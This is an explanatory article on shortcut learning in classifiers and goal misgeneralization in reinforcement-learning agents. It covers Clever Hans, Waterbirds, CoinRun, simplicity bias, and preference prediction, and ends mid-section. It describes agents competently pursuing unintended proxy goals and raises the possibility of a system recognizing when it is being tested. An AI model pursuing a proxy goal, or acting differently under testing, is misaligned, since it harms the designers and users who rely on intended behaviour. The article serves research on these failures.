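# Shortcut learning as a forerunner of goal misgeneralization

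## What shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization are

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to rely on a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but not always elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Research on shortcuts comes from efforts to make machine-learning systems reliable, while goal misgeneralization comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

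The standard illustration of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century. He appeared to read, count, do sums and recognize musical notes, and he gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, his account of the investigation, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes giving the horse the same problems both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. When Pfungst held up cards with numerals on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody did. For addition, Pfungst and the horse's owner, Mr. von Osten, each whispered a number into Hans's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the two men knew the sum.

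Hans was watching the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Pfungst eventually found that the questioner bent very slightly forward after posing a problem, which signaled Hans to start tapping. At the right number, the questioner's head involuntarily jerked up a little, and Hans stopped.

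An earlier round of tests with smaller blinders nearly hid Hans's dependence on sight. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he answered correctly in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse saw nothing, which made it seem that Hans hardly needed to see. A test exposes a shortcut only if it separates the cue from the answer, and it is easy to believe mistakenly that a test has done so.

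In machine learning terms, the numeral on the card is a core feature, a property of the input that the designers (here, the trainer) want the answer to depend on. The head movement is a spurious feature, which correlates with the right answer but doesn't determine it. The two nearly always occurred together in von Osten's courtyard, so a horse that responded to head movements looked just like one that could read numbers.

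### Training, testing and decision rules

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In a neural network the sorting depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and nobody writes the rule down by hand. Developers supply training data instead, that is, example inputs together with the right answers, or labels. (Learning from labelled examples goes by the name of supervised learning.) A loss function turns each output into a number that is high when the output is far from the label, and training adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. The ordinary way of doing this is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, which minimizes the average loss over the training examples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the quantity as

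J(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, n for the number of examples, xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for its label and ℓ for the loss. The formula contains no term for how the model arrives at an answer. If two rules give the same outputs on every training example, they have the same J, even if one of them reads the numeral and the other reads the head.

Developers test a model on data it has not seen to find out whether it has learned more than its training examples. They often also hold back a third set, the validation data, for choosing settings such as the length of training. Usually they split one collection of data at random, which makes the test data independent of the training data and identically distributed ("i.i.d."). A high score on an i.i.d. test means that the model will do well on more data from the same distribution, but doesn't guarantee that it will do well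 on other data. A distribution shift occurs when the situations a model meets later differ systematically from those it trained on. The new data are then out-of-distribution.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use this difference between tests to define a shortcut. They describe four sets of decision rules, each inside the one before, and explain them with the toy problem of telling a picture of a star from a picture of a moon. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

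The outermost set holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer star if there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. The next set holds the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, giving the right output for the training pictures but the wrong one for new pictures of the same kind. The rules that also pass an i.i.d. test form a third set. For the stars and moons, this set has at least three members: a model could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. Only an out-of-distribution test can tell these apart, for instance one that varies the size of the objects or moves them around. The innermost set is the intended solution, here the rule that goes by shape, which passes such tests. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails out of distribution.

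Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, on this problem, and it learned the location rule. It easily sorted new pictures of the familiar kind but did no better than random guessing once location no longer indicated the answer. They point out in a footnote that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut, even with the same training data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the data, and the network's design is one source of that bias.

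People decide what counts as intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that it lies "in the eye of the beholder", and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same point with an example. If someone wants to sort photographs of birds by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the plumage is the spurious one. This seems right, so nobody can identify a shortcut from a model and its data alone without also knowing what the designers wanted. The survey defines a shortcut by what the model relies on, while Geirhos and colleagues define it by how the model performs on different tests. For most purposes the two definitions can be combined: a shortcut is a rule that relies on spurious features, does well on data like the training data, and fails when the correlation no longer holds.

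### Waterbirds

The bird example comes from a dataset that is now a standard test bed. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species "landbird". The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, with the rest on the opposite background.

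Label and background together define four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images in total, with 56 in the smallest group. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on detecting and repairing reliance on spurious features, lists all four counts, which add up to the same total.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Answer of a rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
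| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It scores 0% on both minority groups. A rule that always answers "landbird" gets 76.8%, because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. A learner that minimizes average error therefore gains a lot from using the background, and recognizing the birds perfectly would add only the last five percentage points.

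In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this because they were manufacturing the images, and it made the rare combinations common enough to measure. The background rule gets exactly half of these test images right, but researchers who report average accuracy on Waterbirds usually won't report that 50%. To estimate performance on more data like the training set, Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their share of the training data when they compute the average, and the background rule scores 95% again. The failure is visible in worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, which is 0% for the background rule.

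The pure background rule oversimplifies what networks learn. Networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group, so they had learned something about birds. The rule also misclassifies 240 training images, and a large network can avoid those errors by using the background for most images and memorizing the exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* raises this possibility for models with very many parameters. Such a network would classify every training image correctly and still misclassify a new waterbird in a forest.

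Those 240 images are also evidence, within the training data, that the label does not depend on the background. A harder version of the dataset removes them. *AIM* (2025), which proposes a method for making image classifiers more interpretable, describes the two versions in common use: the original, with its 95% correlation, and one in which every waterbird in training is on water and every landbird is on land. In the 100% version, the background rule and the bird rule fit the training data equally well, so only the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

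Waterbirds was still in use as of June 2026. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a prompt for applying a model that takes both images and text to the task, with an instruction to ignore the background. The classifiers of 2019 could not take such an instruction, so their designers could convey what they intended only through images and labels.

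### CoinRun

Shortcuts in a classifier produce wrong labels, but describing their effect on a system that acts requires a few more terms. In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state of an environment takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number that its designers have assigned to what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. The agent isn't given labels showing the correct action. Reward serves as the training signal, as the loss does in ERM, and it likewise doesn't distinguish between policies that succeed equally well for different reasons.

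CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent starts at the left of each level and sees the screen as pixels. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates a very large number of levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a series of moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random reachable places.

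The trained agent generally ran past the coin. It avoided enemies and obstacles as well as before, reached the end of the level and collected no reward there. The authors conclude that it had learned "move right" instead of "move to the coin". In training, both goals led to the same behaviour, so the reward did not favour moving to the coin over moving right.

"Move right" is the researchers' description of what they saw, and other descriptions fit the same runs. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall, and it took a further experiment to make that unlikely. The coin also had some effect on the agent. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, allowing for chance collisions, and their agent missed it less often. Neither point much changes the main result, which is that a competent agent trained on a correct reward went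 somewhere its designers did not intend.

This is goal misgeneralization. The intended goal was to reach the coin, and the proxy goal, which had led to similar behaviour in training, was to reach the right-hand end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress two features of such cases. First, the feedback in training was correct, unlike in reward misspecification, where the reward itself favours behaviour the designers do not want. Second, the agent stays competent. If the CoinRun agent had run into the first enemy or got stuck at a ledge when the coin moved, that would have been capability misgeneralization, a loss of skill. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous failure, since an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

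CoinRun resembles the 100% version of Waterbirds more than the original, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level and the agent never met the equivalent of a waterbird in a forest. The correlation did not break the same way in every case. When Hans wore blinders, he had no cue left and his answers dropped to roughly chance. The same happened to the star-and-moon network when location stopped being informative. In the minority groups of Waterbirds, the cue is still there but predicts the wrong label, so the background rule scores 0% where guessing would score 50%. The CoinRun agent was in this second situation, because the right-hand end was still there for it to pursue. For a failure to look like the pursuit of a goal, some part of the proxy probably has to remain after the shift.

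### Where the two terms come from

Researchers have studied shortcuts under many names. Geirhos and colleagues list several, among them learning under covariate shift, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Torralba and Efros wrote in 2011 about training data that fail to represent the world they come from, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used the term "Clever Hans predictors" in the title of a 2019 paper. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* includes cases of image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags embedded in the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia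 was there. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed that such failures were symptoms of one problem, which they named shortcut learning. Four years later, the survey still found separate groups of researchers working on the same problem under the names shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour or confounders.

Goal misgeneralization has a shorter history, much of it on internet forums. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related worries back to at least 2016. Participants often drew an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures that care about food and love. In 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, discussed the possibility that training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and that this objective differs from the one it was trained on. They called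 such a model a mesa-optimizer. That August, *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note that grew out of the same collaboration, presented mesa-optimization as a kind of robustness problem. The two dimensions are, roughly, whether a model's abilities hold up off the training distribution and whether its aims do. Langosco and colleagues credit these two texts as perhaps the first to draw this distinction explicitly.

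Hubinger then used the term "objective robustness failure" in 2020 for cases where a system's abilities hold up but its aim does not. The CoinRun experiments first appeared under that name. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguished these failures from the robustness problems usually studied, in which a system stops doing anything useful. A forum post by Koch, Langosco and colleagues described "move right" as a simple proxy that the agent had substituted for the reward. Rohin Shah proposed the present name, "goal misgeneralization", and Langosco and colleagues adopted it for the 2022 version of the CoinRun paper, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. By then the idea also no longer depended on mesa-optimization. An agent can misgeneralize its goal without running any internal search, and Langosco and colleagues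 state that their experiments do not demonstrate such a search.

Their paper cites Geirhos and colleagues' work on shortcuts and describes both problems as "a form of competent misgeneralization". It adds that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where researchers have done nearly all the work on shortcuts. If the CoinRun agent took a shortcut in the same sense as a classifier that relies on the background, then what researchers know about the causes, detection and repair of shortcuts should help with agents too. How much of that knowledge still applies, and where does it fail, once the system can act on its surroundings and perhaps recognize when someone is testing it?

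## Why models learn the unintended rule

A model learns an unintended rule when the training data lack examples that contradict the rule and the learner's inductive biases favor it. Fixing a shortcut requires distinguishing these two causes, because changing only the data or only the learner leaves the other cause in place.

### Data that leave the rule open

The first cause is usually called underspecification, which means that the training data and the loss do not single out one rule. Shah and colleagues describe it in terms of two settings of a model's parameters that both do well on the training data but give different outputs on later inputs. Training can produce either one, depending on the learner's inductive bias and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

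In the simplest example, which involves no neural network, Alice wants a program to book flights for her. The program describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether any part of it is at night (1 if so, 0 if not). It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and books the flight with the highest score. It learns by searching for weights that would have led it to choose the flights Alice booked herself. Her true weights for cost, stops and night are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes higher costs and night flights, and strongly dislikes stops.

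Alice has booked twice, each time from a list of three flights.

| Booking | Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First | rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First | rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second | chosen | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second | rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
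| Second | rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

The chosen flight has to score at least as high as each flight it beat. With c, s and n for the weights on cost, stops and night, that gives four inequalities:

7c + n ≥ 4c + s + n

7c + n ≥ 8c + s

8c + n ≥ 5c + s + n

8c + n ≥ 7c + s

The first and third both reduce to s ≤ 3c, the second to s ≤ n − c and the fourth to s ≤ n + c. These inequalities cap the weight for stops but don't determine the signs of the other two weights. Alice's true weights satisfy them, since −5 is below −3, −2 and −4. The weights [1, −5, 2] also satisfy them, since −5 is below 3, 1 and 3. A program that happens to find those weights books flights as though Alice liked paying more and flying at night. Given a nonstop day flight that costs 4 and a nonstop night flight that costs 9, it scores them 4 and 11 and books the night flight, which Alice would hate.

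Alice took the only nonstop flight both times, so her bookings show little except that she dislikes stops. If she chose the cheap daytime flight in the third case, [1, −5, 2] would no longer fit her choices. But the program could switch to [1, −8, −6], which fits all three bookings and still favours expensive flights. A choice between two flights that differ only in price would show whether she prefers the more expensive one.

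Agents in general can also learn the wrong goal when training rewards it as much as the intended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every situation available for training. The paper proves that if the two goals diverge badly in other situations, a training method that could produce any fully capable agent could produce one that pursues the wrong goal in those situations. In one example, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. As long as the engineer labels every training example correctly, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would answer" earn the same reward. The two predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

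This proof relies mainly on the assumption that the training method favors none of the agents that do equally well in training. Real methods do favor some of these agents over others. The result shows that correct feedback cannot rule out the wrong goal, but not how often training produces it.

### When a few examples tell the rules apart

A correlation can be perfect in training, as in CoinRun, or imperfect, as in the original Waterbirds, where a minority of images contradict the background rule. Even an imperfect correlation can lead a model to learn the shortcut, because a rule that works on most of the examples already removes most of the loss or earns most of the reward, and the remaining counterexamples are often too weak a training signal to correct it.

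Shah and colleagues give an example with an agent on a grid that contains apples, shields and monsters. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and each collision with a monster gives a reward of -1. Shields give no reward, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, so it nearly always made sense to collect shields. The agent was rewarded for eating some apples but never for picking up a shield, so its experience contained the information that shields were useful only as protection.

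In 200-step test episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters early. The agent trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It shifted only partly to the wrong goal, and training on 100-step episodes was enough to prevent the shift.

Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in a maze where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

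### Whether more data would help

Collecting more data does not help if the correlation is perfect and the new data contain it too. A less obvious difficulty arises when the correlation comes from something the model cannot observe.

Suppose a model has to predict whether people will buy ice cream based only on whether they are wearing shorts. Sunshine makes both more likely, but the model has no weather data. Suppose also that people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 10% of the time when it isn't. In a town where it is sunny on 80% of the occasions when people wear shorts, they buy ice cream on 74% of those occasions (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%). In a town where it is sunny on only 20% of those occasions, the figure is 26%. A model trained by ERM on equal numbers of these occasions from both towns will predict 50%, which is wrong in each. More data from the same two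 towns will only bring its prediction closer to 50%.

Training on data from both towns doesn't fix this, because each town's records pull the estimate away from the value that fits the other. The model needs either a training mixture as sunny as the place where people will use it, or some indication of which town each record comes from. The mistake gets worse if someone acts on the prediction, since persuading people to wear shorts won't increase ice cream sales.

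People who make this argument usually have in mind large models trained on huge, fixed collections of text or images. One objection they expect is that these models have such low training error that they must have found the true causes. But if the cause is unobserved, as in the ice cream example, no rule can bring the error to zero. A more speculative objection is that a good causal model of the world might be the easiest way for a sufficiently complex learner to explain so much data. Proponents don't dismiss this possibility, though nobody has shown that it must happen.

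Other objections concern what happens after training. Training data seems unlikely to be so broad that a model never encounters anything really new if people want to use AI for tasks they cannot do themselves, since they will have few examples of those tasks. Developers could keep training a model on the data it encounters in use. That may work for prediction, but a system that acts can change its circumstances faster than the training can follow. Ordinary research to make models more capable might also solve the problem, but models may become very powerful without a sound understanding of causes, and researchers would then have less reason to hurry.

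The argument seems right for a model whose only input is shorts. Large models get much more input, and could often infer the town from other clues in the record. Such a model would do well in both towns but could still be unreliable in a third, where the clues might be unfamiliar.

### Simplicity bias

Where the data leave several rules open, inductive bias helps to decide among them. The best-known bias of neural networks is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers have often cited it to explain why networks do well on new data at all, since a simple rule is less likely to be an accident of the training examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, looked at the harm it can do. (Their first author is Harshay Shah, not the Rohin Shah who proposed the term "goal misgeneralization".)

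They defined a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is always low for one class and high for the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range.

In one experiment, researchers stacked pairs of pictures. In one class, a handwritten 0 stood above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 stood above a photograph of a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, but all four standard image networks trained on the stacked pictures relied only on the digits, the simpler feature. Swapping the digits at random between test images scrambled the networks' answers, while swapping the photographs made almost no difference. The researchers also proved, for a small network and a simpler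 dataset, that training increases the weights on the simple feature and leaves those on the more complex one close to their starting values.

### Gradient starvation

One possible mechanism is gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to Pezeshki and colleagues (2021). Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, the negative of the gradient, and examples that the model still gets badly wrong contribute most to that direction. With the usual two-class loss, an example's contribution is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Since p starts around 0.5, 1 − p falls from about 0.5 to 0.01 once an easy feature has raised p to 0.99. The example then does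 very little to help the model learn features it hasn't already picked up.

An experiment by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues fits this account, although they didn't design it to test gradient starvation. They trained networks on artificial data with one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. When they scrambled all 249 complex features, the networks still ranked the test examples by class with a perfect score of 1.0. When they scrambled the simple feature, the score fell to 0.5. Yet when they removed the simple feature before training, networks learned the complex features from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so the networks had ignored those features only because an easier one was present. The experiment doesn't establish that shrinking gradients were the reason, since it measured only what the networks had learned.

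### Predictive features and easy features

How well a feature predicts the label is separate from how easily a network can extract it. In the experiments so far, the simple feature was also a perfect predictor, so the networks lost no accuracy by relying on it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues next made the simple feature less reliable by giving a tenth of the examples an uninformative value on it. The best rule using that feature alone was then 95% accurate, while a rule using any one of the complex features could still be 100% accurate.

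Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature alone. They classified between 94.0% and 94.9% of the test examples correctly, but only about 50% when the researchers scrambled that feature. The same networks reached 100% when trained on data without the simple feature. An extensive search over training settings did not change the outcome. The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the simple feature allows, so they had probably memorized many of the examples where that feature was uninformative.

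These extreme results come from data designed to elicit them. On Waterbirds, networks do not rely on the background alone. The researchers also say their claim that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones is only a hypothesis. Where the core feature is simpler, the bias toward simple features should favour the rule the designers intended.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put ease and predictiveness into one formula. They treat learning as a problem of compression. To pass on the labels of N examples, one can first describe a rule and then supply whatever information the rule fails to provide. The total cost in bits, apart from a part that is the same for every rule, is

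cost = L + N · D

where L is the length of the rule's description and D is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions make necessary. A learner that minimizes this cost will drop a simple but less accurate shortcut in favour of the core rule when

N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core)

For example, if the core rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per example, the switch comes at 15,000 examples. The formula also shows why perfect and imperfect correlations differ. If the shortcut predicts as well as the core rule throughout the training distribution, the two values of D are equal, and the core rule's total description length stays longer however much data is added. The core rule's total becomes shorter, given enough data of the same kind, only if the shortcut sometimes fails.

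Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images came from several artificial sources. The digit's colour correlated with the label to a degree that depended on the source, and each image had a pattern of pixels at its edge, drawn from a set specific to its source. In one series of experiments, networks trained on few images relied on colour, while networks trained on more images relied on shape. In another, networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the edge patterns when they had more. The patterns predicted the labels better, but a network had to memorize many of them, and they would not help with images from a new source. More data therefore made the networks more robust at first and less robust later.

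Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory on this task, though the formula predicts a sudden switch and the networks changed over gradually. To estimate L, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss until the network had learned it. A simple feature here is one that a network of that kind learns from few examples. The theory predicts which of several features a network will use from how fast it learns each of them separately, but it offers no way to measure simplicity from the data without training a network.

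### The same causes in agents

Langosco and colleagues expect both causes to operate in agents. They think complex environments are full of proxies, so a suitable one is usually available and the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect agents to learn proxies that involve simpler features, or that are denser than the intended goal, meaning the agent has more frequent chances to achieve them.

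The keys-and-chests game in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is meant to show the effect of density. An agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

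Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because keys are a less sparse target than opened chests. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the density. In training, the number of keys also limited how many chests the agent could open, so collecting every key was close to the best strategy. That might be enough to explain the result.

In another maze, the agent had to recognize its goal by appearance. Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem). This suggests that agents learn colours more readily than shapes.

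In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and arrived at a different explanation. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can detect a yellow line in either the red or green grid, and the training does not determine which. An agent that uses the red grid will recognize a yellow gem but miss a green line.

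The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the sequence of training mazes. Given a choice between a red line and the yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. In another 100 agents, trained on plain black backgrounds, about as many preferred a red line to a green one as preferred green to red. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. That choice doesn't fully account for the preference, because an agent's preference between the red and green lines explained only about half the variation in whether it chose the gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

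The original maze also had a flaw. The program shrank the screen before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the original 89% may therefore reflect only which object the agent could see.

Seeds have similar effects in supervised learning. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite work by D'Amour and colleagues, who retrained models with new seeds and got the same accuracy on ordinary tests but different performance out of distribution.

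### Predicting goals from training

Brown and Young asked whether one can predict what an agent will pursue from how it was trained. They trained twelve agents in mazes of 8 × 8 cells, each to reach an object with a different combination of three colours and four shapes, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent further, each copy on one of eight goals, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

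For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 episodes. Training did not require agents to have consistent preferences between such objects, so Brown and Young first checked whether the agents had them. For each agent, they gave every object a score, using a model in which the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores, as with chess ratings. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

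That figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It means the agents' choices were largely coherent, so it makes sense to speak of their preferences. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted those preferences in advance, because the scores are based on the same agent's other choices.

Brown and Young found that shape generally affected the 108 agents' preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Goals from the first training stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent came to value red more strongly and valued the new shape much less than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young compare this to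 gradient starvation, because a feature the agent already values interferes with learning another. It also resembles blocking in animal conditioning, where an animal that already associates one signal with food learns little about a second signal presented alongside the first.

They then built a model that predicts preferences from the training history alone, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. The value v of an object, and the probability P that the agent reaches it when it is the only object in the maze, are

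v = φ · S w

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

where φ marks which features the object has. S is a table that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the value of another. The model simulates each stage of training by changing w in small steps to increase

J = P + τ · h(P)

where h(P) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when P is one half, and τ determines how much it counts. The entropy term keeps P from approaching 1. If the simulation runs long enough, it stops when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted value of τ was 0.698, which gives v ≈ 1.43 and P ≈ 81%. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first one left behind.

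A simplified calculation shows how this produces the patterns above. It ignores S, starts all feature values at zero and rounds 1/τ to 1.4. Training on a red diamond raises its value to 1.4, split evenly between red and diamond (0.7 each). If the next goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 0.7 because it is red, so training adds only another 0.7. Half of that goes to red, which ends at 1.05, and half to cross, which ends at 0.35, while diamond stays at 0.7. An agent trained only on the red cross would have 0.7 for both red and cross, so the earlier training has made red stronger and halved the value of cross.

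The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly picked the more popular object in 87.71% of the pairs, or 79.03% ignoring the option of reaching neither object. Those accuracies are on the data used to fit it, but the model does not seem to have merely fitted noise. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories, its error was 0.1532, compared with 0.1513 on the full data and 0.3679 for random guessing. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than guessing (an error of 0.1851 against 0.3776).

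A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, with an error of 0.2041 on the full data. A version that did not use the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.1534. Earlier goals evidently matter a good deal, but the order in which an agent learned them matters less on average.

Brown and Young's agents mostly went by shape, while Langosco and colleagues' agent went by colour. Both teams used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm. Among other differences, Brown and Young's agents saw images with twice the resolution in each direction, and their red and blue each used a single colour channel, whereas the yellow in the earlier maze overlapped with red. The shapes also differed, and a thin line that often disappears is a poor test of how well agents learn shapes. Neither paper isolates the cause of the reversal, so "agents prefer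 colour" and "agents prefer shape" are about equally unhelpful for predicting a new agent's goal.

Measurements on closely related systems have been more useful. Brown and Young predicted the results of two-stage training from agents trained in only one stage, and Marty and colleagues predicted which feature a network would use from how fast similar networks learned each feature. But this approach requires many training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cut theirs to about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, but they consider such experiments infeasible for the largest AI models.

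Chance also limits how well one can predict which rule a model will learn. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their results do not show how much the preferences would vary between repeats of the same training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the seed, and tested them with various pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and a forecast based on the usual results of this training would have missed it.

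## When an unintended rule counts as an unintended goal

The CoinRun agent and a classifier that relies on the background both learned a rule that their training data did not rule out. Researchers usually describe the agent as having the wrong goal and the classifier as taking a shortcut. Whether the two cases really differ depends on what counts as having a goal, and the two main definitions of goal misgeneralization differ on that.

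### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues base their definition on a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018). The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can explain the same system by its mechanism or by its beliefs and goals. The first kind of explanation works better for planets and the second for animals. Orseau and colleagues describe a "device" by its output for each input and an "agent" by the function it optimizes, then use Bayes' rule to calculate from behaviour alone which description is more probable.

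The calculation compares two quantities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

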